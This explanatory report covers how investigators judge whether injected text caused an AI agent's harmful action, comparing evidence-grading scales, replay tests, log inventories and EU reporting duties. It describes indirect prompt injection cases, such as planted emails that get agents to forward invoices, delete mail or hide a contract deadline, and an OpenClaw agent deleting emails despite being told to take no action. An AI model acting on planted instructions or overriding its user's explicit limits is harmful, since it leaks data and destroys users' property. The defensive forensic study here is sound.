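# Grading confidence that injected content caused an AI agent's harmful action

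## What investigators must decide when an agent may have obeyed planted text

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act, such as by sending email, running code, and editing or deleting files. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and some of them write text meant to make the agent do something the user never asked for. Such text is called injected content, and security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. When an agent leaks a file or empties a mailbox after reading injected content, an investigator has to decide whether the content caused the action and how much confidence the evidence supports.

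### How planted text reaches a decision

Agents run in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it responds with a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model's context is all the text it has at a given step.

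He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the same loop in symbols. At step t the context is

H_t = (T, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1}),

where T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's earlier actions and the O's are observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model then samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, A_t ~ π(· | H_t). The user's request and a stranger's email therefore both feed into the same decision. And because the model samples, an identical context can produce a different action on another run.

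The context also changes in ways the user may not see. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text, and Bolin explains that Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold, in a process called compaction. An email the agent opened early in a session may be condensed or gone by the time the agent deletes something. A claim of exposure, meaning that injected content was in the context before the action, therefore has to refer to a particular step.

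David C explains why a model might act on a sentence in an email by comparing models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine treats commands and stored data differently, and programmers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, nothing in the model's construction marks that text as data. Developers label parts of the prompt by priority and train models to respect the labels, but David C regards this as adding a distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it.

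Planted text need not look like a command. In an example from He et al., one detection tool missed a note describing a "post-onboarding protocol" that required someone to compile all of a company's Slack messages and send them to an outside website.

Most planted text fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers seldom can, but an attempt usually succeeded only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that is closer to an investigator's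 situation. It rebuilt twelve published injection exploits offline and ran five current models on them. The injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with usable logs, and harm followed in 2 of 180 sessions. Several of the same exploits still worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, so how much weight an investigator can give to the fact that an agent read planted text depends on the model.

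### Four questions that reports run together

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording what agents do, argue that current practice conflates what occurred, what brought it about and who is answerable, although each carries its own standard of evidence. Where injection is suspected, it helps to cut a little finer and ask four things:

1. Did the agent perform the action?
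2. Was the agent exposed to injected content before it acted?
3. Did that content cause the action?
4. Who planted it?

Initial reports can wrongly blame an agent. Wang and colleagues cite a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to human error. A victim outside the organisation that runs an agent may also be unable to trace the harm to it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a browsing agent that encounters an injected instruction on a web page and starts extracting data. The owner of the affected system sees odd requests and missing data, but nothing that identifies the deployment behind them.

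Investigators need records to establish whether the model was exposed to the planted text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that the assembled context is usually lost with the request unless someone logged it. Without that log, an investigator may have the malicious email and the list of deleted files but be unable to show that the email was ever in the model's context.

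Who planted the text and whether it caused the agent's action are separate questions. Investigators can firmly establish that the text caused the action without knowing who planted it. A confession from the person who planted it would establish intent but provide almost no evidence that the text worked, since most such texts fail.

People also confuse what caused an action with whether it was permitted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without providing her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool, so the transfer depends on text from outside the request, but the money still goes to the person the user chose. If a tool result instead redirects the money to Mallory, the transfer again depends on outside text but goes against the user's wishes. Because outside content can drive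 an entirely proper action, an investigator has to compare the action with what the user asked for before calling the content a successful injection.

### But-for causes and contributing causes

A but-for cause is one without which the action would not have happened. A contributing cause made the action more likely, or made it possible, alongside other causes. Aviation investigators have long used both ideas. A working paper from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines a cause as something whose removal would have prevented the occurrence or lessened the damage. ICAO's accident investigation rules, Annex 13, also define contributing factors as those whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or lessened its consequences.

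The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants investigators to stop using the term "causes". In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it argues that journalists often read only the paragraph with that heading, and that the word reduces complicated circumstances to a few easily avoided errors and someone to blame. Reports on agents raise the same concern, since "prompt injection" makes a convenient headline. But investigators of agents would lose more than aviation investigators by giving up the but-for question. With good records, they can sometimes run the agent again without the planted email, while a crashed aircraft can't be flown again without the faulty part.

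Because the model samples its actions, one such rerun settles little, and the useful quantity is a difference between two rates:

P(action | do(text present)) − P(action | do(text removed)).

The "do" means that the investigator sets the condition instead of observing it. Wang and colleagues use this form for any hazard named as a cause in a report. If the action is common with the text and almost never happens without it, the text was very probably a but-for cause. If the action occurs in 90 runs of 100 with the text and 60 without, the text contributes, but nobody can say that it made the difference in any single run.

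The but-for test is known to miss causes when more than one is sufficient. Suppose two planted emails carry the same instruction and either would have been enough. If one is removed, the agent still acts, so neither email passes the test and a careless investigator clears both. Sardianos and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups of agents, where an attacker could spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single one is decisive. They propose testing each agent while holding selected events at their recorded values, and measuring what happens when all the agents are suppressed together. Investigators can take a similar precaution with planted emails by removing them together as well as one at a time.

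Even ordinary incidents have several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an injection that makes an agent send a user's private information to a third party. The malicious web page contributed to the leak, and so did the developer's failure to screen the agent's inputs. These two causes call for action by different people.

### Confidence is neither probability nor severity

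A grade is the stated level of confidence in a causal finding. Published grading scales differ in how they express it, but a grade on any scale is easy to confuse with two other quantities.

The probability that an agent takes a harmful action is different from the probability that planted text caused it. Suppose a planted email gets an agent to send out invoices in only 2 runs of 100, but the agent never sends them without the email. If invoices have gone out, the investigator can be nearly sure the email was the cause. Suppose another agent deletes old mail in 95 runs of 100 when a planted email is present and in 90 when it is absent. Deletion was very likely either way, so the email had little to do with it. A low success rate for injections in general is therefore no argument against a finding in a particular case, unless the action also had another likely cause. Confidence also depends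 on the quality of the evidence, since a rate from five reruns on a patchy record deserves less trust than the same rate from a hundred on a complete one.

Severity is also separate from confidence about the cause. Losing a company's production database is worse than leaking one invoice, but the greater harm doesn't make the investigator any surer of what caused it. Severity can have its own causes, as the Annex 13 definition allows. For example, unlimited permission to delete may not change the chance of a bad deletion, but may turn the loss of ten messages into the loss of a thousand.

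### Two constructed cases

The following cases are constructed.

**Case A.** A bookkeeper asks an agent that can read and send mail to summarise the week's supplier emails. One email, sent by an outsider, contains a paragraph telling assistants to forward recent invoices to an address. The agent writes the summary and forwards the invoices to that address, which appears only in the planted email.

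**Case B.** A user asks an agent to "tidy the inbox". The agent, which has permission to delete mail, deletes hundreds of messages. One email in the inbox contained an instruction for AI assistants to clear old mail.

Case A looks easy because the agent forwarded messages to an address that came from the email. Summarising email does not require sending any, and a model is very unlikely to produce a stranger's exact address by chance. If the records show that the email was in the context before the forwarding, there is an association, meaning a traceable path from the content to the action. It is then a short step to identifying the email as a but-for cause, because the agent would not have had the address without it.

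Investigators can't be sure that the address appeared only in the email unless the records are complete. It might also have been in the agent's stored memory or in an earlier message that nobody kept. And if the firm had a standing instruction to forward invoices to its accountant, the agent might have forwarded them anyway, and the planted text would have changed only where they went. The email would still have caused the leak, but the firm would also have reason to examine the standing instruction.

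Nothing about the action in case B suggests that the email caused it. The user asked for tidying, deletion is one way to tidy, and the agent might have chosen it without the planted text. He et al. distinguish attacks that need a tool the user's task does not call for from attacks that only change how the agent uses a tool the task already involves. Case A is the first kind, and case B is close to the second. Attackers can deliberately choose actions that fit the user's task. In one of the competition scenarios designed by Dziemian et al., the planted text has an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks like ordinary triage from the outside.

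An incident in February 2026 ended much like case B, but with no reported injection. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until told to. It deleted hundreds of emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue blamed compaction, saying the inbox was so large that the agent condensed its context and lost the instruction. Yue had also tried to delete every line in the agent's configuration files telling it to be proactive, but said one might have remained. The agent's explanation does not fit the compaction account well. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied that it did and had violated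 it. If one of those emails had contained a line about clearing old mail, investigators could easily have blamed that line for the deletions.

Public incident data give some reason to doubt that injection was the cause. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents with real-world harm, of which 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injection; data loss was the most common harm. By contrast, injection was behind 76 of 89 researchers' demonstrations, so anyone who knows the field mainly through demonstrations will expect injection too often. The catalogue probably still undercounts injection, because an injection that nobody noticed would enter the public record as an agent's mistake, and attackers try to hide injections from the user.

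### What a wrong finding costs

Accident investigators look for causes so that people can act on them. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) calls the final report the foundation for the safety actions that prevent further accidents from similar causes. If the investigators get the cause wrong, those actions address the wrong problem.

Suppose the investigator in case B wrongly blames the planted email. The firm deletes the email, perhaps buys a filter for injected instructions, and considers the matter closed. But the agent still has unlimited permission to delete, and the model still interprets "tidy" as "delete". The agent deletes messages from the next large inbox it is asked to tidy, and the filter doesn't prevent this because there is no injected instruction to catch. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own rebuilt incidents, where replications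 without an attacker produced more harm than replications of prompt injection on all five models.

Suppose instead that the investigator in case A attributes the forwarding to a model error. The firm rewords its instructions or changes models, but the email stays in the mailbox, where the agent may read it again. Its author can still receive invoices at the same address and has no reason to stop, and nobody warns the other firms that received the same email.

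Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented incident in which the obvious cause is the wrong one. A financial firm's assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The possible causes include a corrupted entry in the document store the assistant consults, an injected prompt, a model update, a weakness in the transaction controls, and poisoned training examples. The firm tests the document entry and finds that it does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider, which can inspect the training data, then links the behaviour to poisoned examples. If the firm had stopped investigating at the document entry, it would have removed the entry and kept running the poisoned model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include the possibility that there was no attack and a working model produced a harmful result. Any such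 alternative account is a rival explanation, and case B has several from the start.

An operator can take simple precautions before investigators determine what caused the action. In case B, it can quarantine the email and restrict deletion the same afternoon. The operator uses the causal finding to make decisions that take more time and resources, such as whether to warn other recipients, withdraw the model or change what the agent may do without asking.

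## Scales for grading how sure a causal finding is

Investigators of AI agents have no agreed scale for grading how sure they are of a cause. Researchers proposed several in 2026, and older scales exist for computer evidence, intelligence reports and suspected side effects of medicines. These scales grade different things, even though most run from something like "low" to "certain". For example, a grade for how far to trust a log doesn't show whether the planted text in that log caused anything.

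### Grading the records

Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, proposed a seven-level scale, C0 to C6, for logs and other computer records because courts were accepting such records without considering error rates. A record that contradicts known facts is C0, and one with missing entries or signs of tampering is C1. A single source without protection against tampering is C2. C3 covers sources that are harder to alter but contain unexplained inconsistencies or too little evidence for a firm conclusion. Evidence is C4 if it is protected against tampering, or if several independent but unprotected sources agree. It is C5 if several independent, protected sources agree and only small uncertainties remain, such as clock error. C6 is for tamper-proof, unquestionable evidence, of which Casey knew no examples. Each level has a matching phrase for reports, such as "possible"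 for C3 and "probable" for C4.

In case A, the agent forwarded invoices to a stranger. If the only record of what the model read is a text file on the bookkeeper's own computer, the evidence rates C2. If the mail server separately recorded the agent opening the planted email just before it forwarded the invoices, the two sources together rate C4.

Casey warned that the levels apply to data, not conclusions, since people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data. In Case B, the tidied inbox, a C5 record could leave almost no doubt that the agent read the instruction to clear old mail and then deleted hundreds of messages, but the user's request to tidy would explain the deletions just as well. In a later lecture, *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025), Casey held that forensic computing does not determine the cause of events. On this view, an examiner can only report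 how the evidence looks under different possible causes. That limit is sensible when the examiner has only a disk, but it may be too strict when the examiner can run the agent again.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) uses another scale to grade published accounts of incidents. Level A is for primary evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is for reputable reporting that gives sources for its claims, and level C is for unverified inference, including text found only in an AI-generated answer. A developer's report about its own agent is therefore level A evidence whether or not the developer tested its explanation.

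### Grading who acted and where an action came from

A finding about an agent contains at least two claims: that the agent acted, and that something in particular made it act. The evidence for one can be much stronger than the evidence for the other. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) therefore rate the two separately in *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 documented incidents in which agents departed from rules or constraints. The first rating, actor attribution, is high, medium or low confidence that an autonomous agent performed the action. The second is confidence in the stated reason, which can be high only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. They also recorded the setting, such as a live deployment or a test, and who had reported the incident.

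A developer can often show from its own records that its model acted, but its explanation of why is still a hypothesis. This was true of most of the incidents. Only academic experiments on pricing agents received a high confidence rating for cause. When Anthropic revised its explanation of one group of incidents, the finding that its models had acted did not change.

In case A, investigators could use the agent's tool log and the mail server to establish in an afternoon who acted. The rating for the cause would stay below high until someone compared runs with and without the email, or an independent party corroborated the explanation. Corroboration is weaker evidence than a comparison, because two organisations can read the same trace and accept the same explanation without testing it. Lemieux and Abouzeid excluded incidents involving human-directed misuse, so they did not try their ratings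 on attacks by outsiders.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, classify the origin of an action instead. They installed OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, on a virtual machine and compared copies of its disk before and after various actions to learn what traces it leaves. With those traces, an investigator can work backward from an action to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then classes the action as one of the following:

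- directly instructed by the user
- derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction
- initiated by the agent
- indeterminate

Case B fits the category for ambiguous instructions, at least until someone shows that the planted email mattered. No category fits Case A well. The bookkeeper never asked the agent to forward anything, and calling the forwarding the agent's own initiative would hide the outsider's part in it. An investigator could add a category for instructions from third parties. But the categories would still describe where an action seems to have come from, and an investigator could express doubt only by choosing "indeterminate". Gruber and Hilgert treat this step as interpretation. They warn that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs can't guarantee a unique explanation, because the model's choices vary from run to run.

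In 2022 Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor introduced a simpler scale for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents, which marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Two labels may be enough for sorting a catalogue, but in a single investigation "potential" would have to cover both the leading explanation and one that investigators merely haven't ruled out.

### Grading the cause by the test performed

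Drug-safety assessors have long faced a problem like case B. A patient takes a medicine and falls ill, but might have fallen ill anyway. Under the WHO-UMC system, developed for the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme, an assessor considers the timing, other possible causes and what happened when the patient stopped the drug. For the highest category, the assessor may also need to know what happened when the patient took it again. The categories apply fairly well to planted text, with a removal test in place of stopping the drug.

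| Category | Main criteria for a medicine | Possible equivalent for planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains the event; plausible response to withdrawal; a specific, recognisable event; satisfactory re-exposure if necessary | The text was in the context first; no rival explanation fits; the action stops without the text and, if necessary, returns with it; the action contains a detail found only in the text |
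| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable response to withdrawal | The text was in the context first; rivals are unlikely; the action stops without the text |
| Possible | Reasonable timing; other causes could also explain the event; withdrawal information may be missing or unclear | The text was in the context first, but a misread request would explain the action equally well |
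| Unlikely | Improbable timing; other causes are plausible | The text probably arrived after the agent had acted, and a rival explanation is plausible |
| Conditional | More data needed, or under examination | The investigator is waiting for the provider's logs |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can supplement | The only record of the context no longer exists |

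Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again, but investigators can show an agent the same email a hundred times, with harmless stand-ins for its real tools. The last two categories are also worth copying because they separate a case that is waiting for evidence from one in which the evidence is gone. On a three-level scale, both would probably be rated "low".

Under this system, an assessor can also call a case certain without re-exposure if the report is already convincing, as when a patient has a severe allergic reaction immediately after receiving a drug they had been given before. The stranger's address in case A is similarly convincing evidence. If the records are complete, a rerun would add little to the finding that the email determined where the invoices went.

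In the HANSARD design by Sardianos and colleagues, each tier of evidence limits what an investigator may state, and nobody may claim causation without replay.

| Tier | Evidence required | What the investigator may state | Readiness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the trace | A hypothesis, which does not count as evidence | L0 |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one witness, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | What the record contains; advice on repairs | L1 |
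| E2 | E1 plus support from replay, with a stated interval and the limits of the search | Causation | L1 |
| E3 | E2 plus corroboration by independent witnesses under separate control | Causation, naming a principal | L2 |

A witness here is a recording component that the agent can't influence. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, so naming the principal identifies whose agent did the damage, but not who wrote the planted email.

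The readiness levels describe what the operator prepared before the incident. At L0 the operator had no sealed recording. At L1 it had listed the channels it records, declared its thresholds and arranged to keep what a replay needs, including the model version, the sampling settings and every tool response. L2 adds standing commitments with other organisations, so their records can corroborate the operator's own. An operator that prepared nothing stays at E0 however hard its investigators work afterwards. Sardianos and colleagues expect E1 evidence to be the most common because it takes little effort to produce, and they argue that using it to support an accusation against a named party would lead to confident mistakes.

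Investigators have to stop searching for causes somewhere. If they find nothing, they should report that they found no cause within that limit, and they should not clear anyone on that basis.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) also require replay before reporting a cause. Their system, designed for groups of agents and robots, proposes causes from signed messages and then reruns the incident with each one removed. It reports a cause only if removing it lowers the risk of the bad outcome by at least a margin declared in advance. The replay is exact if the model's weights, the software and the random seeds are fixed. If the model runs on someone else's servers, repeated replays give a confidence interval and a score for how closely the new actions match the recorded ones. The system should therefore rarely report a false cause, and most of its errors should be missed causes.

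Du and Chen's system also produces a number that a reader could easily mistake for a level of confidence. It gives each party a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause an accident, each gets one half, and an investigator can be entirely sure of that figure. If two planted emails were each enough to cause an agent's harmful action, a score of one half would mean that each email shared its causal role with another sufficient cause, not that it had a 50% chance of being involved.

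Neither scheme has a track record in real injection cases. Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as an architecture with several components still to be worked out. Du and Chen tested their system on groups of models solving arithmetic problems and on incident structures drawn from robot accidents. Their system assigned no blame for the genuine accidents among those incidents, while language models acting as judges always blamed someone.

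### Should the grade follow the investigator's access?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun start from the investigator's access to the system. Confidence is high with white-box access, medium with grey-box access and low with black-box access. White-box access means having the model's weights and training data, as its developer does. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, document store and tool records, but not the model's internals. Firms that rent a model usually have this level of access, and they consider it the most common in practice. An investigator with black-box access, such as an outside regulator, sees only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour.

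In the invented case of the financial assistant, three parties investigate the same events and reach conclusions with different grades of confidence. The provider links the events to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm's test of the document entry and its finding that the transaction checks ran as configured support a conclusion of medium confidence. The regulator builds a surrogate, a model meant to behave like the original. With it, the regulator can show a pattern of harmful advice but can't determine whether the cause is a fault in the model or something in the input, so its conclusion is low confidence. The provider has also updated the model by then.

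Grading by access has practical advantages. Investigators know their access on the first day, and they can't overstate it to support a conclusion they prefer. Access also determines which tests are possible. The regulator in the example can't rerun the model version that did the harm because it is no longer in service. Sardianos and colleagues, who grade by evidence, accept the same limit. They would withhold E2 if a provider can change a closed model without notice, since an interval calculated on a different model would be meaningless.

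But access only determines what an investigator could do, and the grade should describe what the investigator found. The provider's "high" in the example depends on tracing behaviour to training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that such methods are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce, and that investigators should treat them as indicators, not automatic proof of causality. The final report in their example also marks the externally observed behaviour as low confidence because the model has since changed. The update makes the behaviour harder to explain or reproduce, but the transcripts still show that it happened.

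Access is an especially poor guide to confidence when the suspected cause is planted text. The most useful evidence is the context the model was given, and the firm running the agent is often more likely to have kept it than the company that trained the model. White-box access, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it, can include those records, but they point out that access is often fragmented in practice, and a provider may have the weights while the customer has the emails.

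Case A shows how far the two approaches can diverge. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm rents its model from a provider.

| What the investigator has and does | Grade by access (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) | Tier (Sardianos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm reads its ordinary logs | Medium | E0 |
| The firm reads its ordinary logs and reruns the agent with and without the email | Medium | E0 |
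| The firm reads a sealed, complete trace | Medium | E1 |
| The firm reads a sealed, complete trace and reruns the same model version with and without the email | Medium | E2, if the result is clear |
| The provider, which has the weights, reads the same sealed trace but reruns nothing | High | E1 |

If access alone decides the grade, the firm gets "medium" whether it has read one log or run two hundred controlled replays. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would no doubt expect more analysis before anyone signed a report, but their three levels do not depend on how much analysis was done. They present the workflow as a starting point and have not evaluated it on a body of real investigations.

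The tiers also have a weakness, in the second row. A firm that kept ordinary logs and ran a careful removal test has learned something about the cause, yet it stays at E0, where its result doesn't count as evidence. That rule may be reasonable in a court case where the parties have reasons to doubt each other's records. But a firm that followed it when deciding whether to warn the other recipients of a planted email would be ignoring the best evidence available.

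On balance, the grade should be based on the test. The quality of the records and the investigator's access should be listed beside the grade, as reasons the test might be wrong. *Audita* comes close to this by reporting the same replay check as exact on a fixed system and statistical on a hosted one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing an attribution as a structured claim that includes the supporting evidence and the reviewer's confidence. It also cautions that a counterfactual test does not prove an attribution, partly because the world may change between attempts. For example, if the bookkeeper's mailbox has received new messages since the incident, a rerun on the live mailbox no longer tests the original decision.

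### Words, numbers and ranges

Most of these grades are words, and people read words differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, tried to tie them to odds in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, published by the CIA. In one of Kent's examples, a briefer describing an airfield says "almost certainly" to show that the case is a 90% one and not a 100% one. The US intelligence agencies now have a fixed list. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, also known as ICD 203, sets seven bands:

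| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts must also assess plausible alternative explanations and should, where appropriate, identify what would change their judgment. For case A, a report could read: "The planted email very likely caused the forwarding. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because the firm did not keep the agent's stored memory."

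Separating likelihood from confidence has not ended the confusion. A critique by the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 but not released until 2024, found that agencies used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence, that analysts appeared to default to "moderate", and that senior readers struggled to understand what the levels meant. The confusion arises partly because the two scales overlap. The critique calls it nonsensical to forecast with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow. Similarly, an investigator with an incomplete log and no replay can't sensibly write that an email "almost certainly" caused an action.

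Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, but they can look more exact than the evidence behind them. In an example from Casey, the clocks of 350 computers on a university network suggested that a time stamp was accurate to within about 13 hours, with 95% confidence. The calculation left out five machines whose clocks were more than a year slow, and it assumed that the university's computers resembled those involved in crimes. Casey called the result highly suspect. For a single log entry from a break-in, Casey judged the combined uncertainty effectively impossible to calculate and used the verbal scale instead.

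Drug-safety specialists have mostly made the same choice. *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* reports that methods based on Bayesian probability are more credible but less accepted, because the calculations are complex. The WHO-UMC guidance states that no system of this kind has been shown to estimate precisely and reliably how likely it is that a drug caused an event. It adds that standard categories can reduce disagreement between assessors but can't prove the connection or remove uncertainty.

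Investigators of agents are better placed to use numbers, because they can replay a run and count how often the harmful action recurs. A range is more informative than a single figure. Suppose the agent in case A forwards the invoices in all 5 reruns with the email and in none of 5 without it. The difference is 100 percentage points, but with so few runs, a standard 95% interval stretches from about 39 to 100. If the agent forwards them in 94 of 100 reruns with the email and in none of 100 without it, the difference is 94 points and the interval is much narrower, from about 87 to 97.

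The interval covers only sampling error. It does not widen if the provider has changed the model or if the log is missing an earlier message that contained the same address. Du and Chen account for missing messages by reporting responsibility as a range that widens when the record is incomplete, but there is no obvious way to quantify the other gaps. A report can give the measured rates and their interval, then state in a separate sentence how much confidence the records and the replay deserve, and why. Giving only one of these would mislead readers, because the interval alone seems to cover all the uncertainty and "moderate confidence" alone doesn't show how many times the agent was run, if at all.

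### Legal thresholds for a causal link

The law can require a company to report an incident well before anyone could justify a high confidence grade. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident.

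The European Commission (2025) uses a but-for test for causation in its September draft guidance. An incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. Indirect causes also count, and the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, gives the example of an AI system that supplies an incorrect medical analysis.

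For reporting, the link that matters is between the AI system and the harm, so a provider doesn't need to establish first whether planted text caused the system's action. A bookkeeper's email assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but suppose an agent in a high-risk system leaked data as the agent in case A did. The tool log would connect the system to the leak on the first day, when the planted-email explanation might still be at E0. The provider would have to report the leak and could describe the injection as a hypothesis.

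The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although its practical effect is probably small for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act's timetable. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 73 is not among the exceptions. The duty covers high-risk systems, but the sections that define those systems and set their requirements apply only from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also changed where some reports go. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, providers under the exclusive competence of the EU's AI Office must report directly to it.

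Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55, which the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice covers. The code calls for a root-cause analysis of serious incidents, which is harder than establishing a link between a system and a harm. A developer could satisfy the but-for test by showing that its model sent the data. To explain the root cause, the developer would also have to say why the model sent it, and a planted email would be one possible reason.

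## What logs and traces can show

An investigator usually starts with whatever the operator's systems recorded before anyone suspected a problem. Good records can show what an agent did, what it had read beforehand, and in what order. But they cover one run in which the planted text was present, so they can't show what the agent would have done without it.

### An inventory of the records

Ezell and colleagues published a table that matches each kind of record to the causes it can help identify. They group causes into system factors, which come from how developers built the agent; contextual factors, which come from its task, tools and inputs; and cognitive errors, meaning visible flaws in how the agent handled them. For a suspected injection, the most useful records are these:

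| Record | Claim it supports | Claim that fails without it | Causes it bears on (Ezell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context at each step | The model had the planted text when it chose the action | Exposure; also that a detail such as an address appeared nowhere else | System (standing instructions); contextual (user's request, outside text) |
| Tool calls and results | The agent took this action, with these details, after reading that result | That the agent acted, and not a person or another program | All three for actions; contextual for the state of the tools |
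| Retrieved documents and memory as they stood | What the email or memory entry contained when the agent read it | That the text on file today is the text the agent read | Contextual |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and how it sampled | That a later rerun tests the same system | All three, mainly for reconstruction |
| Permissions | The agent was able to take the action | That loose permissions contributed to the harm | Contextual |
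| Approvals | A person agreed to the action or refused it | That the agent had consent, or acted against a refusal | Not listed |
| Change logs | What the operator or provider altered before the incident | That a recent update played no part | System |

Planted text is part of the outside information in the agent's context, and Ezell and colleagues' table links such information only to contextual factors. A saved copy of an email containing planted text shows a condition the agent faced, but the investigator also needs the agent's outputs to say anything about how it responded.

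Separate copies of the standing instructions, the user's request and every email may not show what the model was given, because the software may have cut a long email short or replaced it with a summary. Stored text can also be changed or deleted after the model reads it. The agent in case B, which deleted hundreds of messages while tidying an inbox, may have deleted the planted email along with the rest. An attacker can also edit a malicious web page after the attack.

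Records of the agent's permissions need a date for the same reason. If the operator restricts deletion on the afternoon of the incident, an investigator who checks the settings a week later will see permissions under which the agent could not have done the damage.

Change logs can show that an update came shortly before an incident, which makes it a possible cause, but they seldom establish whether it was the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had complete records of its own changes, yet Ezell and colleagues note that it could only hypothesize that several changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination.

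Commercial audit logs often hold less than the inventory calls for. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistant list the files and emails that Copilot accessed, whether each access succeeded, and whether a detector found an injection attack in any of them. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft warns that the audit log contains only an identifier for the conversation, not a transcript. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's incident playbook sends investigators to separate products for the text of prompts and responses. An investigator can tell from the audit log alone that Copilot opened a particular email, and perhaps that a detector flagged it, but not whether the email changed what Copilot did next.

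### The order in which evidence disappears

Computer forensics has an old rule that investigators should collect first whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt it to AI systems, with the most short-lived evidence at the top:

1. The memory of the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite
2. The assembled context
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
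4. The working memory of the computer that runs the agent software
5. Logs of requests and responses, if anyone turned logging on
6. The document store that the agent searches
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory
8. The model's weights
9. The training data and the history of how developers produced the model

When the suspected cause is planted text, the second item on this list, the record of each context sent to the model, is the most valuable. The software builds a context for one request, sends it to the model and then has no further use for it. An agent that makes ten tool calls, one at a time, goes through eleven contexts in a single task. Operators have reasons not to save them all, since doing so takes storage and puts private correspondence into another set of files. An investigator can recover a context only if somebody logged it or intercepted it on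 its way to the model.

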